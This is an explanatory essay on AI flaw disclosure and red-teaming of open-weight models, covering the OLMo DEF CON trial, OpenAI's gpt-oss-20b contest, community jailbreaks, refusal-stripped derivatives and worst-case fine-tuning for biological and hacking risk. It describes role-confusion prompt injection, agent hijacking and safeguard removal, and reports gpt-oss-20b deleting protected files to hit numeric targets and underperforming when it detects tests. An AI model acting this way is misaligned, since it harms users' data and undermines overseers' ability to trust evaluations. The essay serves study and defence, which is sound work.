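Cattell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face and AI Village, a group that runs hacking events, adapted the software disclosure procedure to AI. They first had to decide what people should report. Users expect a model to make mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little. A spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one missed email, but a reliable way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting.

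They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer states both in the model card, a document published with the model. The intent covers what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope covers its limits, including known problems the developer does not plan to fix soon.

Under their procedure, a tester submits example inputs and outputs and explains which statement in the card they contradict. The developer checks whether the examples support the tester's claim and whether the behaviour really contradicts the card, and can reject the report if the tester picked unrepresentative examples. Suppose a card states that a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of request. It would be normal for the model to answer five of 100 fair attempts. Fifteen answers would be strong evidence against the stated rate, because chance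 alone would produce at least that many in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. A tester who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer.

The developer would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions to check whether the flaws have returned. Keeping the examples is especially useful for open-weight models because people who build derivative models could run them on their own copies.

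Cattell and colleagues also want accepted flaws to have reference numbers, as software vulnerabilities do. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a central, neutral body to assign them. In software, these numbers are linked to standard product names, so a company can check whether it uses an affected product. AI has no equivalent naming system, so a hospital that uses a renamed derivative of Llama might not recognise a warning about Llama as relevant.

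The main weakness of judging models by their cards is that a developer who promises little can be held responsible for few flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast Llama 2's extensive card with the sparse card of a model that Mistral meant others to build on. They suggest that a use should come into scope once it is common enough, even if the developer never listed it. They would measure how common a use is by its share of users or number of deployments, but the developer of an open-weight model has neither figure for copies that people run themselves.

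### The trial on OLMo

In August 2024, hackers tried this approach on OLMo, an open-weight language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at the DEF CON hacking conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, which gave participants many claims to contradict. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The judges came from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, so the trial was a weak test of the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues had proposed.

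Many participants were used to software security, where one working attack is enough, so they submitted single prompts that got past the safeguards. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts alongside $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so the judges had stopped paying for those by the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections, and later when the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but the $50 prizes kept him going until he could demonstrate systematic failures. He won $2,350 in total.

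Judging was also slow because each report needed something like a small scientific review. Some required expert knowledge, for instance to tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous. According to a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on the second day the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. Other developers would face the same problem, but requiring English gives up one of the main advantages of outside testers, who can check languages that the developer's staff don't speak.

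The judges also found that many reports were partly about the event's own set-up. OLMo was running with WildGuard, a separate model that looks for harmful requests and answers. When WildGuard detected a problem, the organisers' system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants did not know about it. A report on an open-weight model has to separate flaws in the weights from flaws in the set-up, because a flaw in the weights is in every copy, while a badly connected filter affects only the people who connected it that way.

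The prize-winning report concerned legal advice. Its author asked OLMo to summarise a Nevada law on "AI sanitation" that did not exist, and OLMo supplied a bill number and a description. He submitted eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20 before awarding a larger prize. Ai2 then changed the model card to warn against relying on OLMo for professional advice. Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants had not seen.

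McGregor and colleagues think this change substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because Ai2 changed the card during the event but not the weights, so a lawyer who never reads the card would get the same invented bill. McGregor and colleagues also expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reported jailbreaks, but the trial could not show whether they did.

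The trial showed that hackers with little experience of testing AI can produce sound evidence of a flaw if someone has time to coach them. The organisers ran it in public, so it did not test an embargo. McGregor and colleagues leave open what a developer should disclose, how soon, and which flaws it has a duty to fix.

### Reports that affect many companies

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper they wrote with 32 others. The paper proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it breaks, and gives some measure of how often it occurs. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone who could help, including developers, hosting services, sites that distribute models, app makers and government agencies. It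 would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and could extend the delay while companies prepared protections.

The group had in mind flaws that transfer, where an attack on one company's model also works on another's. Open-weight models make this more common, because every unmodified copy has the same flaw and many derivatives probably do too. A tester cannot be expected to know all the companies involved, so a coordinator would be even more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

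Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built an online form that lets a reporter send one report to whichever developers, security agencies and public databases they choose. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, while eight coordinated with other organisations, and they found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. CERT/CC, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form. *FLARE-AI* leaves to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so the makers of derivative models may still not receive reports that affect them.

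### Legal protection for testers

Testers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers publish rules of engagement setting out what testers may do, and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against anyone who appears to have followed the rules. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, note that companies' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, which can deter good-faith testing. HackerOne runs disclosure programmes for other companies, so it would gain business from wider reporting, but its concern is reasonable.

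This is less of a problem for someone testing downloaded weights on her own computer. She doesn't need an account with the developer, though the model's licence and the law still apply. The problem returns if she wants to check whether the flaw affects a hosting company's service or a shop's chatbot, because she would then be testing somebody else's system and a promise from the original developer would not protect her.

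HackerOne has therefore supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research, and has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to AI researchers. Neither would depend on each company's goodwill. Some tests would still put the tester at legal risk. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the output as evidence may be a crime, so FLARE-AI does not take these reports and instead directs people to the appropriate authorities.

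### Which developers take reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI problems specifically. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

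The nine companies that Piao and colleagues considered the most active supporters of AI reports include Hugging Face, as well as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have all published open-weight models. OpenAI has channels for reporting security holes and harmful content, and it has invited reports on an open-weight model at least once, in a contest on gpt-oss-20b.

It is less clear whether these companies' regular channels cover downloaded copies. Piao and colleagues did not report on open-weight developers separately. The survey behind FLARE-AI included forms from only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so neither study shows where a tester should report a flaw in DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Z.ai's weights.

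Many channels also exclude the kinds of flaw that red-teamers tend to find. Of 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted them, and only one of seven accepted hallucinations, where a model makes things up. Meta excluded problems that people could not consistently reproduce, but this is less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because the developer can run the same weights with the same settings. One of OpenAI's reasons for excluding a problem was that it "cannot be fixed directly". That reason would exclude almost every problem in weights that people have already downloaded.

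If the developer has no suitable channel, a tester can report to organisations that cover any company's system. CERT/CC takes reports of security vulnerabilities, lets the reporter stay anonymous and coordinates with those affected. The AI Vulnerability Database also takes reports of other hazards, so it would suit a finding like the one on OLMo's legal advice, but it doesn't coordinate a response.

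Testers should be careful about signing non-disclosure agreements. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad ones. A tester who signs one to report a flaw in a hosted model at least gives the provider a chance to protect every user, but if the model is open-weight, she might give up the right to warn people whom the developer has no other way to reach.

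### Following one report

Suppose a tester finds that a popular open-weight model, when used as an email assistant, can be tricked into forwarding private messages. She can demonstrate the trick reliably, and nobody seems to be using it yet.

A researcher who finds a flaw would normally start with the developer, which can confirm it on its own copy of the weights, warn the team working on the next model, and prepare a filter or a corrected version. If the developer has gone out of business or doesn't reply, she can still approach others, and CERT/CC's guide allows her to inform deployers directly. Telling deployers is optional for software, but it may be the only useful step for an abandoned open-weight model.

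The next people to tell are the companies that host the model for paying customers. They are few enough to contact privately, and each can protect all its customers at once. An embargo is most useful here because customers can be protected before any attacker reads about the technique. But hosting companies compete, and the more of them the researcher tells, the greater the risk of a leak.

The makers of derivatives are harder to deal with. Many of them name the original model on their Hugging Face pages, so a coordinator could contact those with the most downloads, but telling all of them would be close to publishing the flaw. The makers would also need the researcher's test examples to check their own models, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some derivatives and made it worse in others.

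Private users are notified last. Neither the tester nor the developer knows who most of them are, so only a public announcement can reach them, and attackers can read it too. These users include companies that run the model on their own servers and may have the most private email to lose.

The embargo should end when the developer and the main hosting companies have had time to add protections. Waiting longer doesn't protect private users, who remain exposed without knowing it. The tester also shouldn't wait for corrected weights if a filter or a change in permissions would protect people sooner. Hosting companies can probably make these changes within days or weeks, so a 90-day embargo would often be too long.

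The one good reason for a tester to wait longer is that the developer may be about to release a new model with the same flaw, and a delay could let it fix the new weights before releasing them. But the tester should set a date for publishing her findings, or the developer could use one release after another to put off publication. She should publish sooner if the attack method leaks or attacks begin.

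### Publishing a flaw that will not go away

Publishing a vulnerability warns deployers, but it also gives attackers a method that will keep working on any copy whose owner does nothing. With ordinary software, that method usually becomes less useful as people install the patch.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined this trade-off for AI research that people could misuse. The debate at the time concerned GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI withheld for several months in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where people often favour openness. One of two students who replicated GPT-2 pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

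Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness suits software partly because attackers are fairly likely to find a vulnerability themselves, so publishing it tells them less. The vendor can also often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates spread it. Where these conditions fail, publication may help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that this happens more often in AI than in computer security, partly because AI misuse exploits human habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

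Their closest parallel to an open-weight model is a master-keyed lock. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The locks were spread across the world, and the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up the master-key system.

The comparison supports caution about disclosing flaws in weights, but the balance between the benefits and harms of publication depends on the fault. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly discussing research that makes misuse possible, rather than faults in a particular model. They observe that publication matters most to attackers who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. For a jailbreak, these are mainly customers who want to misuse somebody else's chatbot, since people who run the model themselves don't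 need a jailbreak. Publishing how often jailbreaks succeed, without the prompts, gives a buyer most of the information she needs but helps those customers little.

Publishing the email trick in full is more dangerous, because the attacker cannot change the victim's copy of the model and so needs the method. Deployers can act on a warning without seeing the exact wording. They need to know which models are affected, what an attacker could make those models do, and which permissions to remove. The tester can share the working examples with people who need to test a filter.

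A backdoor calls for the opposite choice, which is to publish the details. Deployers need the trigger phrase to block it, so a vague warning would be almost useless. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the phrase. Publishing it would reveal it to other attackers, but the hosting companies can block it before publication.

Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because someone else may find it before private users have been warned. The developer would also feel less pressure to act. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite research on ordinary software finding that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute see similar promise in bug bounties for AI safeguards. For open-weight models, though, the pressure would mainly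 improve the next release.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that withholding a method achieves nothing because somebody else will soon publish it. Every researcher could use that argument, so they suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. For most flaws in public weights, a sensible rule would be to publish the warning promptly and withhold the method where deployers can protect themselves without it. This will not keep the method secret for long, since anyone who reads the warning can download the model and search for the method in private. Deployers should use the time before then to protect themselves.

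## What have bug bounties and community jailbreaking achieved for open models?

A bug bounty pays people to look for flaws, whereas coordinated disclosure helps testers who have already found one. A company that pays for flaws in its hosted model can then repair the model for everyone. It can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a bounty on such a model must serve another purpose. The clearest example is a contest that OpenAI opened on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss-20b.

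### The contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI published two models that day. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the larger, gpt-oss-120b, needs 80GB of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on most desktops and laptops with 16GB. The contest covered only the smaller model, so people could enter without renting data-centre hardware. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered ten prizes of $50,000, or $500,000 in all.

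Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported flaws, according to the contest page, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025). For each flaw, they had to supply the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce the result. Each team also had to write up its methods. OpenAI was particularly interested in behaviour such as deception, sabotage, destructive use of tools, and deliberate underperformance in tests.

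Entrants could prompt gpt-oss-20b and examine its internal calculations, but they could not retrain it or otherwise alter its weights. This ruled out the easiest way to misuse an open-weight model, which OpenAI had studied before release by fine-tuning the models for harm. The contest therefore tested the model with its built-in safeguards in place, as most well-meaning people run it.

Four of the seven judges came from outside OpenAI: Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. An exact duplicate of a known problem scored zero for novelty.

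Sources disagree about the contest's size. A copy of the contest page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but it probably dates from before the deadline. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a German machine-learning centre, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. Two prize-winners or runners-up also give more than 600 submissions, so the higher figures are more likely to be right. OpenAI paid an average of about $800 per submission, but about 590 teams received nothing.

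### What the entrants found

The best-known winning entry showed that the model could mistake text written by a user for its own reasoning and trust it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) later reported in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that such attacks raised the success rate on a standard jailbreak test from near zero to about 60% and worked on every model tested. The blogger ndurner mentions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the finding also applied to o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, so OpenAI learned of a flaw in its commercial products by paying for one found in an open-weight model.

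Another winning team, from University College London and the AI governance company Holistic AI (2025), looked for weaknesses that appear only when a model works as an agent. One of its attacks succeeded 67% of the time against an agent but never against the model alone. A company that builds an agent on gpt-oss-20b should therefore test the whole agent, even if the model has passed safety tests. Holistic AI sells software for that kind of oversight and promoted it in the same announcement, so it had a commercial reason to stress the difference.

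Some entries were more useful to ordinary users than to attackers. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a contest entry from Northeastern University, found that gpt-oss-20b puts numerical targets ahead of other instructions. The team asked the model to clear out a folder of ten files but keep the three important ones. When the important files came last in alphabetical order or the names were in random order, the model deleted at least one important file in all ten runs. When the important files came first, it did so in one run out of ten.

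Deleting 90% of such a folder is impossible if three in ten files must be spared, so the target conflicts with the safety instruction, and the model tended to try to meet the target. When the team asked it to delete "most" of the files instead, the dangerous behaviour disappeared. Anyone who runs the model can therefore avoid the problem by leaving numbers out of such requests, without new weights from OpenAI.

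Lin and colleagues also found that the model got stuck repeating itself on 162 of 200 harmful test prompts when they set it to always choose the most likely next piece of text. An operator can change that setting too.

The judges also recognised entries on weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model reasoning about its own rules, and on the model's tendency to underperform when it detects signs of a test. ndurner received an honourable mention for the second finding (*Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*). Deployers can do little with it, but testers need to know about it because other safety tests are less reliable if a model underperforms when tested.

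### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI does not appear to have published a repaired gpt-oss-20b, a report on the contest or a collection of the winning flaws. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to classify content. OpenAI does not intend them for chat, so they do not replace the original.

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI explains which of the outside reviewers' pre-release recommendations it applied and why, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2025). No similar explanation seems to exist for the 600 contest submissions.

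The most visible progress in fixing a contest-winning flaw has been in OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the kind of attack Ye and Cui submitted succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the drop to GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent attacks, and uses those attacks to train its other models. It says an early version of GPT-Red discovered the flaw, and does not mention the contest.

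The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the discovery as independent and calls the prize-winners' work "concurrent", but gives no date for the discovery. OpenAI writes that it had trained GPT-Red's predecessors over the previous six months, which would be in 2026, whereas Ye and Cui had to submit their entry by 26 August 2025. The GPT-Red team may still have found the flaw without reading the contest entries, even though three OpenAI employees were on the judging panel. If so, OpenAI was slow to use the contest's early warning, since it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with the flaw still there.

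The published gpt-oss-20b still has the flaw, and Ye and colleagues demonstrated the attack on it in 2026. The hosted models now mostly resist the attack, but Ye and colleagues doubt that they have the right fix. The models seem to resist it by learning to distrust their own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues consider a safety problem in itself.

### What the sponsor buys

A few weeks later, OpenAI ran a very different bounty on its hosted GPT-5. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten biology questions. A team that needed several jailbreaks to do it could win $10,000. Testers had to apply or be invited, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

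These terms suit a company that can act on a report. OpenAI would want to block a single jailbreak that works on every question, and secrecy gives it time to do so. Judging is also quicker than in the Kaggle contest, because the judges only need to check whether testers got the ten answers. But the public learns almost nothing from such a bounty, and people who run other models can't use the findings to protect themselves.

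OpenAI paid for research on gpt-oss-20b that other people could read. Entrants kept their findings private only until the deadline, and the rules gave credit for reusable tools. Publishing the findings made more sense than keeping them secret. For instance, if OpenAI had kept the file-deletion problem to itself, users would not have known to change their requests.

Developers can also share the cost of a contest. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which had a prize fund of $171,800. Participants attacked agents built on several models without knowing which models they were, which made it harder to target one company. Experts from the British and American government institutes, who did not work for the developers, judged the results.

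Companies may soon pay people less for routine attacks. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human participants in another contest, where the target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, though GPT-Red had the advantage of testing its attacks on the model before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The Kaggle contest encouraged participants to look for new kinds of attack by giving high marks for novelty.

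### Jailbreaking without pay

Most people who jailbreak open-weight models aren't competing for a prize. Some are curious about how the safeguards work or want recognition for beating them, while others want help with something harmful. Many are annoyed by refusals. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, noticed hostility to the gpt-oss models among open-source users, who felt the models were too cautious to be useful or that safety training had made them worse at other tasks. The team spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally robust against prompt-only jailbreaks.

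Others had more success, and their methods spread quickly. While the contest was still open, people posted jailbreaks for gpt-oss-20b on X and Reddit, and the Chicago team described one on a blog. Lin and colleagues collected these jailbreaks and tested three for their own contest entry. The best of the three, which volunteers had shared for free, worked on 23% of 30 harmful prompts at the model's normal settings. When the researchers added a tool that searches through many possible answers, they got at least one harmful answer for 73% of the prompts.

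The researchers asked for the Chicago team's code but received no reply, so they reconstructed the method from the blog post. Their version worked on only one of the 30 prompts, though it did better in a separate test. Leaving out the details of an attack can therefore slow people down a little, even when they know roughly what to do.

The three public methods all required more control over the model's input than a person has when typing messages into someone else's chatbot. Mainly people who run the model themselves have that control, so the attacks were more useful for studying the safeguards than for misusing the model. Lin and colleagues found other flaws themselves. Some of these, including the one about numerical targets, can be exploited with ordinary messages alone, so they matter more to a business with a chatbot on its website.

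### Republished copies without safeguards

Each user has to apply a jailbreak themselves, and it may fail on some requests. When somebody removes the safeguards from the weights and publishes the result, everyone who downloads that version gets a model that no longer refuses, even if they don't know how to jailbreak one.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face by searching for two labels their makers commonly use. Developers often publish new models, so the total has probably grown since. The search is a rough measure because it misses derivatives with less obvious names and can count several compressed copies of the same model separately. A label also doesn't prove that the safeguards are gone or that the model is capable of much harm. A better estimate would require grouping the copies by their original model, testing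 them, and finding out how many people use them.

Someone who strips a new model of its refusals within days of release has run a free test of its safeguards, and the developer can learn from the result when it trains the next model. Posting the stripped weights lets others confirm that the method worked, but it is also dangerous because it gives them a model without refusals. A tester could provide much of the evidence by publishing success rates and sharing the weights only with other researchers. However, many of the people who make these derivatives want a model without refusals and aren't trying to test anything.

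Such models have legitimate uses, including red-teaming. In some of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal OpenAI model trained to help without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to write attacks is of little use for red-teaming. Outside testers don't have access to that model, but they can download a derivative that does a similar job. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to stop criminals from using it, but that precaution is no longer possible for an unsafe derivative once someone has posted it.

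The harm is clearest with image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, with little chance of moderation or detection.

### Was the contest mainly publicity?

Two days after the Kaggle contest opened, Jen Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, questioned what it would achieve. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025), she praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, but pointed out that it was asking only for new flaws and had not made clear which ones it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Familiar harms such as abuse imagery, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots also got little attention in the contest's topics. She wanted OpenAI to explain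 how it chose which risks to address and whether findings led to changes. Without that, she wrote, outsiders could not tell real safety work from "sophisticated accountability theater".

OpenAI justified the contest by saying that "every new issue found can become a reusable test" and that new attacks lead to stronger defences. The contest produced material for tests, because entrants had to document the flaws they found in a standard format with examples that others could run. But the results are spread across hundreds of entries of uneven quality. Someone would have to check and combine them before another developer could run them all on a new model, and OpenAI does not seem to have done this.

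Old attacks also become less useful as tests because developers can train models to resist them. Ye and colleagues note that leading models have scored almost perfectly on standard collections of attacks, but skilled people who kept adapting their attacks still broke them nearly every time. OpenAI reports a smaller gap for its own GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the earlier contest that it used to assess GPT-Red worked on the model, but GPT-Red's new attacks in the same scenarios succeeded just under 4% of the time. Results on a public test set can show that a developer has dealt with known attacks, but they are weaker evidence that the model will resist new ones.

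Contests also produce too few entries to train a model on. With 600 teams and a limit of five flaws each, the Kaggle contest could have produced at most a few thousand. Wallace and colleagues write that models trained on small collections of attacks soon learn to resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

There is stronger evidence that the contest trained testers. Ye and Cui, whom Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* (2026) describes as independent researchers, worked with an MIT professor to turn their entry into a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop in October 2025. Some entrants were already professionals, and no one has tracked how many of the rest continued to test models. Even so, the $50,000 prize was good value because it led two independent researchers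 to develop their contest entry into a general explanation of why AI agents get hijacked.

Weedon was right about accountability. More than a year later, OpenAI still has not published what it did with the findings. But besides generating publicity, the contest paid for useful research and made it public. It looks much less effective as a way to make gpt-oss-20b itself safer.

### If the contest had run before the release

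OpenAI could have held the same contest on a hosted version of gpt-oss-20b and published the weights afterwards. Every copy would then have included any improvements from the start. The contest was scheduled to take just under six weeks from opening day to the announcement of winners, so the release would have been delayed by at least that long, plus time for fixes.

Six weeks would have been enough to address some of the findings. OpenAI could have put a warning about numerical targets in the model card, where people would see it when they first downloaded the model. It might also have fixed the problem with further training. The flaw that Ye and Cui found would have been much harder to fix, judging by how long it persisted in OpenAI's hosted models, but OpenAI would at least have known about it in time to choose between postponing the release and publishing the model with a warning.

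If the contest had used a hosted model, participants could still have found most of the attacks, but some of the research would not have been possible. Ye and Cui used the model's internal calculations to show why their attack worked, and Lin and colleagues studied those calculations to explain the repetition. OpenAI could not have expected the weights to stay private if it had sent them to 5,900 people. It could have let everyone send prompts and given the weights to a few trusted teams, but this would have favoured people it already knew.

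A contest before the release would also have required more secrecy from OpenAI. If entrants had published jailbreaks before the release, attackers would have had them ready on the first day. An agreement to publish after the release, or after a fixed number of weeks if OpenAI kept postponing it, would have protected the model without keeping the findings secret permanently. Fewer people might have entered, because part of the attraction in August 2025 was a new OpenAI model they could download and keep. But even a smaller contest could have led OpenAI to change the weights before releasing them.

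## What does outside testing before release involve, and has it changed a release?

Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models, it brought in only a handful of outside reviewers, mostly to help estimate what a capable criminal could turn gpt-oss-120b into. Entrants in the later contest instead looked for flaws in gpt-oss-20b as OpenAI had shipped it.

### Testing copies that do not exist yet

A refusal score describes a model only as released, and an attacker can change the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study behind the gpt-oss release, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the roughly 20% estimated for human experts.

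In worst-case fine-tuning, testers play the attacker. They make a modified copy of the model that is as dangerous as they can make it, measure what it can do, and keep it private. OpenAI did this in two stages. First it trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. Then it trained the model on the dangerous subjects. The first stage shows what the model can already do, and the second estimates how much more capable an attacker could make it.

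The result depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled team with specialist data and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It also used its own best training methods, which few criminals could match. But the assumption left out better-funded groups. METR, one of the outside reviewers, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for anyone to develop further.

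Other developers make different assumptions about the attacker or don't state any. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that this makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker's assumed technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial.

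Even a careful estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Testers can show that a modified copy is able to do something dangerous, but if they fail, someone with better data or tools might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that they did not try training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

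### What OpenAI found

OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b against its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High.

For the biology tests, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. The data included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It still could not match the experts at finding mistakes.

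SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also tested the modified model. On four automated tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average. In a wider assessment that included manual red-teaming, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Training on 264 hacking puzzles made much less difference. On professional-level puzzles the modified model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss-120b completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early.

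An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might suit someone privately searching open-source code for security flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. We can infer little from this about today's open-weight models, which UK AISI found to be only months behind the best closed models at hacking. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

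### Comparing a model with what is already available

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another gives them little. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public.

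OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. On SecureBio's four tests, the modified gpt-oss-120b scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own tests and found that on most of those tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. It concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not advance them significantly.

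OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes its conclusion more cautious, because fine-tuning those models in the same way would have narrowed any lead that gpt-oss-120b had.

A bigger problem is that the standard of comparison kept changing. The arrival of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 made the release of gpt-oss-120b look like a smaller step without making the model any safer. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

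Small increases in capability from one release to the next can add up. Suppose each new open-weight model scores four points higher than the best one before it, which is about the gap SecureBio measured. No single release would look alarming, but after five the best public model would score 20 points higher, and no developer would have had to decide whether the total was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the absolute risk of a release as well as the marginal risk. Doing so will restrain a developer only if it has a fixed limit that outsiders can check.

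### What the reviewers could and could not change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini, a hosted model, and could question the study's researchers for an hour. Three reviewers may have been enough, because reviewing a method depends more on expertise than on the number of reviewers. But they could not replace the thousands of people who later searched gpt-oss-20b for unexpected flaws.

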